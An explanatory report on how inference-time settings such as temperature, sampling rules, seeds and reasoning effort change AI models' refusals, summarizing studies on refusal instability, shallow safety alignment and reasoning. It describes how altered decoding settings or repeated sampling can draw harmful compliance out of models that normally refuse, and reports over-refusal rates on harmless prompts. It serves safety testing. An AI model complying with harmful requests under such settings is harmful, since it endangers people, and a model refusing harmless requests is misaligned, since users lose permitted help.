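# How Inference-Time Settings Change the Safety Behavior of AI Models

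## What are inference-time settings, and what can they change?

An inference-time setting is a choice, made when running a trained language model, that changes what the model writes without changing the model itself. Training fixes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. Inference means running the trained model. Whoever runs it can still choose how much randomness goes into each word, how long the model reasons before it answers, how many attempts it makes, and how much time and money to allow for each answer. A configuration is one complete combination of these choices. A default is the setting that applies when nobody chooses another.

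Two companies can run the same model, send it the same request and get different behavior because their settings differ. This matters for safety because a developer may test a model under one group of settings while customers use it under another. How much it matters depends on which setting differs, since each affects the model in a different way.

### From scores to words

A language model writes in tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) puts the usual size at tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far, including its own output, and computes a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The surrounding software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and appends it to the text. The model then computes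 new scores for the next position.

The conversion from scores to probabilities uses a formula called the softmax, with a temperature T:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here z_i is the score of token i and p_i is its probability. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing one token's probability by another's gives exp((z_i − z_j)/T), so the ratio depends only on the gap between their scores divided by the temperature T. Suppose there are just three candidates, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

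| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Temperature changes how often unlikely tokens come up, but it doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, which is the same in every row. Aboulalaâ (2026) shows in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that as T approaches 0, all the probability moves to the top token, and as T grows without limit, every token becomes equally likely.

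Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token. Software usually treats a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. Greedy decoding produces only one of the many texts the model could write, and that text can be an unusual one. If the top token has a probability of 0.9 at each of fifty steps, a run at temperature 1 matches the whole greedy text only about once in 200 tries. In that case, a test under greedy decoding evaluates a text that users at temperature 1 would rarely see in full.

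### Sampling rules

Temperature alone leaves every token in the vocabulary with some chance of being chosen, even absurd ones. Aboulalaâ roughly calculates that if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token text is almost certain to include at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake. A sampling rule deals with this by removing some tokens before each draw and scaling up the remaining probabilities so they add to 1.

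Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and its weakness is that k is fixed. With k at 40, it keeps forty tokens after "The capital of France is", where one would be enough, and also forty at the start of a story, where hundreds might be reasonable. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed top-p, or nucleus sampling, to address this. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.9 or 0.95. The set can shrink to a single token when the probabilities are concentrated and grow to around a thousand when they are spread out.

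Min-p sets its cutoff relative to the most likely token, so a min-p of 0.1 keeps every token at least a tenth as probable as that one. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) designed the rule for high temperatures, and an example in their paper, *Turning Up the Heat*, shows why the combination of settings matters more than any one of them. The example is a sentence about rainbows that stops just before the word "light", which has a probability of 98.3% at temperature 1 but only 34.4% at temperature 3. Top-p then raises it only to 38.2%, because the higher temperature has flattened the distribution and many odd tokens now fall within the top-p cutoff. Min-p keeps only "light", at 80.9%, and "sunlight", at 19.1%. Readers therefore learn rather little about a configuration from its temperature unless they also know the sampling rule. The order of operations matters too. Aboulalaâ notes that temperature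 is conventionally applied first, then top-k, then top-p.

Customers cannot always adjust these numbers. OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many developers' models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as no longer supported on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

### The seed, and why temperature 0 is not fully repeatable

Once the list is ready, the software randomly draws a token from it. This is like dividing a line of length 1 into pieces, each as long as its token's probability, and choosing the token whose piece contains a random number between 0 and 1. Computers generate these numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed, weights, input, sampling rule and numerical conditions produce the same text.

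In a commercial service, a user who sends the same prompt twice at temperature 0 may get two different answers, because the numerical conditions can change between requests. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to ordinary computer arithmetic, in which the order of additions affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the computer rounds the 0.1 away; doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the server adds numbers. The scores therefore shift very slightly with the traffic. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains, a shift in the last digit is enough to change which score is highest when the top two are nearly equal. The two answers can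 then differ from that point on. No setting available to the user will necessarily prevent this.

In a chat, a different token may change only the wording, but it can have larger consequences in an agent, a system in which the model's output triggers actions such as searches, payments or code edits. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer-support agent given the same message might ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account first in another, and recommend passing the case to a human in a third. Each action changes the agent's next input, so the runs can become increasingly different. Fixing the seed helps only partly, because a web page or database can change between runs.

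### Reasoning effort, budgets and parallel attempts

Temperature and sampling rules act on one token at a time. Other settings change how many tokens the model produces to reach an answer, which changes its test-time compute, the computation used to answer a request.

A reasoning model writes intermediate reasoning before its final answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide, this reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which customers pay for but do not see. Customers can influence the amount with a setting called reasoning effort. OpenAI's levels run from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", but individual models support only some of them.

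Effort is a much looser control than temperature. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting, as used in its Claude models, as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Anthropic's software writes the effort level into the prompt, and the model responds to it, presumably because it learned in training what each level calls for. Nothing in the computation forces a particular length. Anthropic warns that the same level does not produce the same amount of reasoning on Claude Sonnet 5.5 as on Claude Sonnet 5. Lower effort also leads to fewer and shorter tool calls, and when Claude Haiku 5.5 is given a long agent prompt, it is more likely to skip a search or a check at low effort.

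A reasoning budget is a limit in tokens on how long the model may reason. Google Cloud offers one for models earlier than Gemini 3. Developers have been moving from fixed budgets to adaptive reasoning, in which the model decides for each request whether to reason and for how long. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide to running Claude on Amazon's cloud, older Claude models require a budget, while many newer ones return an error if a request contains one. Under adaptive reasoning, a model may answer a simple factual question without reasoning at all. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* states that no effort level guarantees reasoning on every request, so knowing that a model ran at "high" effort is not enough to tell how much it reasoned about a particular question.

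Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a cap on total output as a hard cutoff that doesn't change how much reasoning the model plans to do. If the model reaches the cap halfway through its reasoning, it stops there, and the customer may receive a truncated answer or an empty one. Low effort also saves tokens, but it shortens the model's reasoning, whereas a tight cap may interrupt it.

Test-time compute can also go into parallel attempts. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of inference methods, distinguishes rules for picking single tokens from methods that call a model many times. A system might generate twenty answers and take the most common one, or have a second model pick the best. Repetition makes rare behavior more likely to appear at least once. If each attempt independently has probability q of producing an unwanted output, the probability that at least one of n attempts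 produces it is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For q = 1% and n = 100, that is about 63%. Whether the output reaches anyone depends on how the system selects among the attempts.

### Time and cost

A latency budget is the longest time that a product allows for a response. It limits reasoning because the model generates tokens one at a time. At a hundred tokens a second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take 100 seconds, which may be fine for a research assistant but is far too slow for a voice assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* reports that the company lowered the default effort of its coding tool because long reasoning was making the screen appear frozen. It reversed the change about a month later, after users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent.

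The alternative is to keep the reasoning and serve the model faster or more cheaply. This is often up to a hosting provider, a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it. A provider can process more requests per batch. It can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them. In theory, this does not change the large model's probabilities. Another option is quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer digits. Quantization is a borderline inference-time setting because it changes the stored weights, but it requires no new training and customers may be unable to detect it.

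### Refusals, honesty and how developers report on them

A refusal is a response that declines to do what the user asked. A model's refusal rate is the share of a given set of requests that it declines. Over-refusal is refusing harmless requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

Models acquire most of this behavior late in training, from comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of two answers is better, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and training adjusts the language model's weights toward answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and adjusts the weights directly from the comparisons. If the comparisons favor declining a request for bomb instructions, declining becomes more probable but not certain, and no separate rule enforces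 it. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research suggesting that safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens of a response. If so, a refusal would depend largely on whether the model samples an opening like "I can't", which temperature could affect.

Honesty is harder to define. A model is honest to the extent that it asserts only what it represents as true, admits uncertainty and does not mislead people about what it has done. This differs from accuracy, since a model can represent a false claim as true and assert it honestly. A low temperature does not necessarily improve either one. In Aboulalaâ's account, high probability means that a text is typical, and a typical statement may be false.

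In a safety evaluation, researchers give a model a prepared set of requests or tasks and score its responses for harmful, dishonest or otherwise unwanted behavior. Developers report the results in a system card, which they publish when they release a model. Every result comes from a particular configuration, even if the system card doesn't state it.

### What falls outside the definition

Fine-tuning, system prompts and external filters also shape a deployed model's behavior, but they are not inference-time settings. Fine-tuning is further training, which changes the model's weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company places ahead of the user's messages. External filters are separate programs that screen requests or responses and can block them. In practice, the effects of all three are easy to confuse with those of an inference-time setting. For example, within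 weeks of lowering the default effort of its coding tool, Anthropic also added a line to the tool's system prompt limiting the length of replies, and a bug was deleting earlier reasoning from some sessions. From the outside, the three problems looked like one general decline in quality.

The boundary between settings and instructions is least clear for reasoning effort. The effort level is included in the prompt, and a developer can get a similar result by writing "Answer directly without deliberating." A practical difference is that effort levels come from a short published list, so a tester can try all of them, which is impossible with instructions.

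## How do temperature and sampling rules affect refusals?

Suppose a model can open its reply to a harmful request in only two ways, with a refusal ("I can't") or with agreement ("Sure"), and the refusal scores 4 points higher. With two candidates, the softmax formula reduces to

$$p_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4/T}}$$

| Temperature | Chance that one sample refuses | Chance that at least one of ten samples complies |
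|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.97% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 16.6% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 71.9% |

The model and its scores are the same in every row. Under greedy decoding, this model would refuse every time, so a tester who relied on that setting would see no risk.

Sampling rules can cancel the effect of temperature or preserve it. At temperature 1, a top-p of 0.95 removes "Sure", because the refusal alone has more than 95% of the probability. At temperature 2, the refusal has only 88.1%, so "Sure" stays in. A top-p of 0.8 would remove "Sure" at both temperatures, and a top-k of 2 or more would never remove it. Similarly, *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) found that in real models, harmful answers remained possible outputs more often under top-k than under top-p.

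Software normally applies the temperature before the sampling rule. If it instead chose the candidates at temperature 1 and then applied the higher temperature, a top-p of 0.95 would remove "Sure" however high the temperature was. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) tested how this reordering affects the quality of long texts. With top-p at 0.95 and temperature at 1.5, reordering raised the score of two small Qwen models from 1% to 25%. The experiment did not cover refusals, but the "Sure" example suggests that reordering might also help models keep refusing at high temperatures.

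The example is heavily simplified. A real model can refuse or agree in many ways, and the gap between the two varies from prompt to prompt. A reply that opens with "Sure" may still decline later or contain nothing useful. Raising the temperature can also make refusals more common. If "Sure" leads by 4 points, raising it from 1 to 2 increases the chance of a refusal from 1.8% to 11.9%. A higher temperature moves the odds closer to even, so whether it leads to more harm depends on where the odds started.

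In 2023, Huang and colleagues showed that changing decoding settings could make open models answer harmful requests they normally refused.

### Why the first few tokens matter

The example assumes that a reply's opening determines the rest, which is more accurate than it sounds. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two chat models 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a small Gemma model opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

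They then took the base versions of such models, which had no safety training, and started each reply for them with a refusal phrase. The Llama base model's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The model had already learned from ordinary text that instructions rarely follow "I apologize, but I cannot".

Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by changing only the opening of an answer. To check whether it does, Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each trained model and its base version at each token of a set of harmful answers. This measure is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. It was much larger over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

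Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain this in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. When a model trains on a written refusal, the push on each token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 5%, the push is 0.95. If it gives a later token 90% because the refusal has already begun, the push is only 0.10, so training mostly affects the opening. Their proof assumes that later tokens are nearly certain, but in their measurements on two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose steeply after the opening and then levelled off far below 1. The theory therefore describes only a tendency, but it is strong enough that a high temperature can do the most damage when the model samples the first few tokens.

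Training can also reduce this weakness. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on examples in which a reply starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. The attack success rate fell from 54.9% to 11.3% in a test that varied the decoding settings and counted any harmful answer as a success. The effect of temperature therefore depends partly on how the model was trained, and results from one generation of models may not carry over to the next.

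### How often the verdict changes

In *The Instability of Safety*, published in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, Larsen (2026) measured how often the same prompt gets a different response when only the temperature or the seed changes. He tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from two standard test sets, with no added text designed to defeat safeguards. Each model answered each request under 20 configurations, which combined four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) with five seeds. Top-p and top-k were switched off. A separate language model labeled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

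Larsen's stability index for a prompt is the share of the 20 responses that carry its most common label:

$$\text{SSI} = \frac{\max(n_{\text{refuse}},\, n_{\text{partial}},\, n_{\text{comply}})}{20}$$

A prompt with 16 refusals, 3 partial answers and 1 full answer scores 0.8, and Larsen calls prompts that score below 0.8 unstable. By this measure, 6.7% to 12.0% of prompts were unstable, depending on the model. Many more flipped, meaning that their responses did not all get the same label. The table gives the share of prompts that flipped among the five seeds at each temperature and across all 20 configurations.

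| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

For every model, inconsistency rises most between temperatures 0 and 0.3. A company that lowers the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 may therefore gain less consistency than it expects, and with Qwen 3 it would gain almost none. Some prompts flip even at temperature 0, partly because of small numerical differences between runs and partly because the judge is inconsistent.

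Flips are more common on some topics than others. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found 112 about copyright, such as requests to reproduce a protected passage. Of these, 89.3% were unstable, and their average index was 0.568. Requests about hacking averaged 0.862, and the 15 about self-harm averaged 0.990, with none unstable. Larsen suggests that responses flip when it is unclear whether a request is harmful, which fits the copyright result. If so, a test set's overall flip rate depends heavily on its mix of topics, and the same models would look much steadier on a set without copyright prompts.

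He also finds that, within each model, prompts with more compliance have lower stability. This is partly because of how the index is calculated, since any compliance lowers the score when a model refuses nearly everything.

Larsen measured how far a tester could trust a single response from Llama 3.1 8B. One label drawn at random from a prompt's 20 labels matched the majority label 92.5% of the time. Agreement rose to 95.1% with three draws and 97.8% with ten. When he fixed the temperature and compared one response with the majority of five seeds, they matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at 1.0. Larsen recommends one sample per prompt for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when a test pools several temperatures.

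The recommendation suits testers who want the model's usual response, but it can miss rare failures, because 19 refusals and one harmful answer still count as a refusal. The 98.7% figure needs the same caution, since it shows only that greedy decoding gives consistent verdicts about greedy outputs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that greedy decoding hides every harmful answer that is not the model's top choice. Safety tests often draw just one output per prompt, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026).

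### Unstable does not mean more harmful

Across Larsen's four models, full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at temperature 1.0, where refusals were also least stable. He suspects that the higher temperature made some responses too incoherent to count as help. This is plausible because top-p and top-k were off, which left every token in the vocabulary available. Another possible reason, as in the reversed version of the two-opening example, is that more randomness produces more refusals when a model leans toward complying, and these flips to refusal also count as instability.

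Many of the flips also don't involve full compliance. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average flip rate across the four models dropped from 24.9% to 11.4%. The lower figure is the more important one for safety, because it means that on roughly one prompt in nine, a model complied fully under some configurations and held back under others.

### Temperatures up to 2

In their study of refusal-gated decoding, Howard and colleagues tested higher temperatures on seven open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They used 2,650 prompts, of which 1,300 called for a refusal and 1,350 for an answer. They first recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten responses to each prompt at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 to see how many of those refusals survived. Three judge models voted on whether each response was a refusal, and a separate detector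 identified gibberish, which did not count as a surviving refusal.

At temperature 2, an average of 91.9% survived. The figures for the lower temperatures come from averaging their results for each model and test set in the same way.

| Temperature | Greedy refusals that survive, on average | Refused prompts where at least one of ten samples is a coherent non-refusal, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
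| 1.0 | 96.8% | 3.2% to 17.2% |
| 1.5 | 95.1% | 5.9% to 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 91.9% | 14.5% to 38.2% |

A temperature of 2 is well above normal. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) lists default temperatures for several open models, including 0.6 and 0.7 for two Qwen models and 1.1 for Seed-OSS-36B, so the first row is a better guide to everyday use. Even in that row, the worst model failed to refuse, at least once, about one in six of the prompts it refused under greedy decoding.

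Failures are concentrated in fewer prompts than the two-opening example would suggest. At temperature 2, Qwen2.5-7B gave a coherent non-refusal in 6.2% of samples on harmful prompts that it had refused under greedy decoding. If every prompt had the same risk, about 47% of them would fail at least once in ten tries. The measured share, for a slightly wider set of prompts, was 25%. Some prompts fail repeatedly, which agrees with Larsen's finding that instability is concentrated in a minority of prompts.

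Survival also leaves out the new refusals that sampling sometimes produces where greedy decoding gave an answer. On the largest of the three test sets, Qwen2.5-7B kept only 90.7% of its greedy refusals at temperature 2, but its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell only from 75.6% to 73.2%. For the smallest Gemma model on another set, the rate rose from 83.5% to 85.1%. The largest fall was in Qwen3.8-27B, from 88.3% to 78.7%, and gibberish accounts for some of it. Temperature clearly changes which harmful requests get through, but its effect on how many get through is smaller and less consistent.

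These results also depend on the sampling rules. Six of the models ran with their developers' default or recommended settings, including fairly strict top-p and top-k limits. When Llama 3.1 ran at temperature 2 with its default rule, a top-p of 0.9 and no other limit, the detector flagged 99.97% of its outputs as gibberish. Before they could measure its refusals, Howard and colleagues had to switch the model to a rule that adapts its cutoff to the spread of the probabilities.

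### A fix that checks the opening first

Refusal-gated decoding tries to keep the variety that a high temperature brings without losing refusals. It works in four steps:

1. The software reads the prompt and starts a reply with greedy decoding.
2. After each token, it compares the reply so far with a list of known refusal openings for that model.
3. If the reply stops matching, the software throws it away and samples a new one from the prompt at the high temperature.
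4. If the reply keeps matching, greedy decoding continues to the end and the user receives that refusal.

At temperature 2, this method raised the average share of refusals that survived from 91.9% to 98.3%. The software discards the trial reply, so prompts that go on to sampling keep the same output distribution they would have without the method. The added delay is small because most replies that aren't refusals fail the match within a few tokens, and the software reuses its work on the prompt. For requests the model does not refuse, the median response took 2.2% to 4.3% longer. Generating a full greedy reply before deciding whether to sample would have nearly doubled the time.

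Because the method preserves the outcome of greedy decoding, it offers no protection when greedy decoding complies with a harmful request, and it also preserves refusals of harmless ones. At temperature 2, the share of harmless prompts that the models answered was 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points lower with the method than under plain sampling. The method also misses refusals that open in unusual ways, such as by changing the subject or objecting to the question. Replies that begin by agreeing and then decline were rare, at 31 of 8,512 greedy refusals.

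The experiments behind the method also complicate the account of first tokens, because refusals did not depend entirely on one exact opening. Qwen2.5-7B began 87 of its 91 greedy refusals on one set of harmful prompts with "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, 43% of samples differed from the greedy wording within the first four tokens. On harmful prompts that the model refused greedily, the share of samples with a standard refusal opening fell from 72.5% at temperature 1 to 47.3% at temperature 2, but coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. The model mostly declined in other words, such as "I would advise against".

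One reason may be that whether a model refuses is largely determined before it generates the first word. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt, and it predicted almost perfectly whether the greedy reply would be a refusal. A faster variant of their method uses this prediction to skip the trial reply in clear cases, which cuts the added delay to at most 0.5%. The first tokens still matter, but a model that is already likely to refuse can begin a refusal in many ways, and random sampling has to miss all of them to avoid one.

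### Reasoning models and the PreSafe tests

Howard and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever a model offered it. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two reasoning models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They had trained both with their own method, PreSafe, which teaches a model to decide whether to refuse before it starts to reason. They varied temperature, top-p and top-k separately and counted the harmful requests that the models failed to refuse.

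Failures generally rose with temperature, top-p and top-k. Temperature had the largest effect, and on the harder of two test sets the failure rate climbed steeply above 0.8.

This seems to conflict with Larsen's result, in which compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1.0. The studies used different models, prompts and judges, so no single difference explains the gap, but the sampling rule may contribute. Larsen drew from the full vocabulary, whereas Chen and colleagues normally use a top-p of 0.95, which removes much of the nonsense that can spoil a harmful answer. If that is the reason, a company that combines a high temperature with a sampling rule designed to keep text coherent could see more harmful answers than Larsen did.

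The PreSafe result also has the least evidence behind it of the three. It covers two specially trained models, and GPT-4o-mini, the judge for this test, tends to label harmless responses as harmful. When Chen and colleagues compared four judge models against their combined verdict, about 23% of the responses that GPT-4o-mini flagged were false alarms. The upward trend is therefore more believable than the exact failure rates.

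### Judges, short outputs and small models

In his revised paper, Larsen checks how much of the instability comes from the judge. His two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed on 89.1% of the responses that both labeled. When he kept only the responses they agreed on, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Judge error explains only part of that drop, because discarding disagreements also removes borderline responses where the model's behavior really does vary.

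A cleaner check uses prompts to which a model gave exactly the same text five times at temperature 0, so any difference in the labels must come from the judge. Claude, the judge, gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. It ran at its default temperature of 1.0, so its labels could vary even when the text didn't. Larsen concludes that at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 came from the judge rather than the model.

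Howard and colleagues compared their three-judge panel with human readers on 50 responses. The panel matched the human majority on 45. On the other five, the panel labeled the response a refusal and most of the humans did not, although the humans were split each time. Fifty responses are too few to correct the main results, but if the pattern holds, the panel counts some non-refusals as refusals.

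Both studies also cut responses off, Larsen at 512 tokens and Howard and colleagues at 128. A refusal is usually clear well before then, but 128 tokens are often too few to tell whether a model that started to help would have given anything dangerous. A non-refusal in these experiments is best read as a failure to decline, whether or not a harmful answer followed.

It is unclear whether larger models refuse more consistently. In the Gemma 4 family, the share of refused prompts that got at least one non-refusal in ten samples at temperature 2 was 20.3% for the smallest model, 38.2% for the middle one and 14.5% for the largest. The share was higher for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 (28.4%) than for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 (20.6%). These figures show no trend that could be extrapolated to frontier models, which are far larger and go through different safety training.

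None of these studies measured refusals in a frontier model at several temperatures. In the nearest evidence, *The Injection Paradox* (2026) tested how often GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a particular brand to shoppers at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0. The rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, which could be due to chance with 50 to 100 runs per condition. This is mildly reassuring about temperature in general, but it may not apply to refusals, because the safety training that concentrates on a refusal's opening words has no obvious counterpart in brand recommendations. Customers can no longer raise the temperature on models such as Claude Opus 4.7, but they can still send the same request repeatedly.

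## Does more reasoning make a model safer?

More reasoning could be expected to make a model safer because it gives the model a chance to work out what the user wants, recall the rules it learned in training and change course before the user sees anything. A model that answers at once has to decide how to treat a request within its first few words. Reasoning might also help the model recognize that an alarming question is harmless, which would reduce over-refusal. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) note in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that several safety methods based on written rules depend on this expectation.

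### When the model has to infer the goal

The clearest gains come from requests whose harmful purpose is never stated. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on harmful goals that the models had to infer from the text. When the same goals were stated plainly, the models almost never fulfilled them, and 95% of responses were safe on average even inside a text of 64,000 tokens. When the models had to infer the goal, an average of 55% of responses were safe with no added background text, and 42% were safe at 64,000 tokens.

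Fu and colleagues then varied the reasoning effort of GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The table shows how often it responded safely to inferred goals.

| Reasoning effort | No added text | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% |
| High | 92% | 63% |

Without added text, nearly all of the gain comes from moving to medium effort. With the long text, high effort adds another 23 points, but more than a third of the responses are still unsafe. The medium-effort figures match the model's results in the main 15-model comparison, which used recommended settings. Someone who read only that comparison would see that 40% of responses with long texts were safe, but not that a customer who chose low effort would get 12%.

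A judge model scored each response from 1 to 5 for how far it fulfilled the harmful goal. Only a 5 counted as unsafe, so responses that gave partial help still counted as safe.

To see what the extra reasoning does, Fu and colleagues took the smaller GPT-oss-20b's responses at 16,000 tokens and sorted them by what went wrong in the model's reasoning.

| Effort | Average length of reasoning | Safe | Failed to recognize the harm | Complied with a warning |
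|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

The first 1,600 or so extra characters of reasoning raised safety by 53 percentage points, and the next 1,900 raised it by 16. Most of the improvement came from recognizing harm that the model had missed at low effort. The model seems to have understood the texts well enough, since it correctly inferred harmless goals 95% to 100% of the time in the longest ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that working out a goal and judging it compete for a limited amount of reasoning. This would explain why higher effort helped more with goals that took more steps to infer. They also caution that reading a model's reasoning cannot prove that better recognition caused the gain.

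A high score on this test is also not quite the same as good judgment. A model that refused everything would score 100%.

### Refusing more or judging better

Ri and colleagues gave four open models 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt with reasoning on and 32 with it off, and recorded whether most responses in each setting were refusals. The result was the same in both settings for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. No model improved on both sets. Reasoning made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more willing to answer both kinds of prompt, and made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both.

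One explanation is that whether a model will refuse is largely determined before it starts to reason. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier's balanced accuracy in predicting whether the final answer would be a refusal was 76% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. Howard and colleagues had found much the same in models with reasoning switched off.

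The reasoning that follows could still overturn this early leaning, so Ri and colleagues cut it off partway through and had the model answer eight times from that point. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, their measure of disagreement is

$$4q(1-q)$$

The measure of disagreement equals 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. After a fifth of the reasoning, its average was already below 0.2, roughly what a 95-to-5 split would give. Making the models reason past their natural stopping point didn't change this result.

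The reasoning text can be misleading about whether a model is deliberating. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning samples contained at least one reversal, in which the model leaned toward refusing and then toward answering, or vice versa. Most reversals (71% to 92%) had no measurable effect on the final answer. The rest nearly always pushed the answer in the direction the text suggested, so these models do deliberate, but rarely.

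Reminding a model of its safety rules while it reasons can make it more cautious about harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Ri and colleagues tested three methods that insert safety reminders into the reasoning. In Olmo, the rate of harmful compliance fell from 70.6% to between 31% and 38%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 21.2% to between 44% and 49%. A plain instruction to think step by step has less effect. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), adding one slightly raised the rate of false refusals in some models and slightly lowered it in others.

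Recognizing harm doesn't guarantee a refusal either, as the "complied with a warning" column above suggests. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked the internal signs of refusal in several reasoning models. In the poorly aligned ones, these signs stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that the reasoning of most frontier models rarely turns harmful, but when it does, the answer tends to get worse instead of recovering. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) found that raising the reasoning effort from low to high gave OpenAI's open models no added protection against deliberate attacks.

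### Tasks where longer reasoning does worse

So far, reasoning has at worst moved a model's mistakes from one kind of prompt to another. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) went looking for tasks where it makes a model plainly worse. They built three kinds:

- counting questions padded with irrelevant details
- predictions of students' grades from data that include misleading clues
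- logic puzzles with many interlocking constraints

In one counting question, the user has an apple and an orange, mentions a riddle about the probability that they are particular varieties, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 answered such questions correctly almost every time without reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. In the task of predicting grades, longer reasoning led it to rely less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress.

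Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they used the built-in effort levels of OpenAI's models and gave the other models a token limit along with phrases such as "think harder". In the natural version, they set no target, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. The two methods sometimes gave different results. When the counting questions contained five distracting details, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest natural answers to 30% on its longest, but there was no such drop when they controlled the length.

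These tasks are deliberately artificial, and the same models showed no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. The results show that longer reasoning can hurt performance, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

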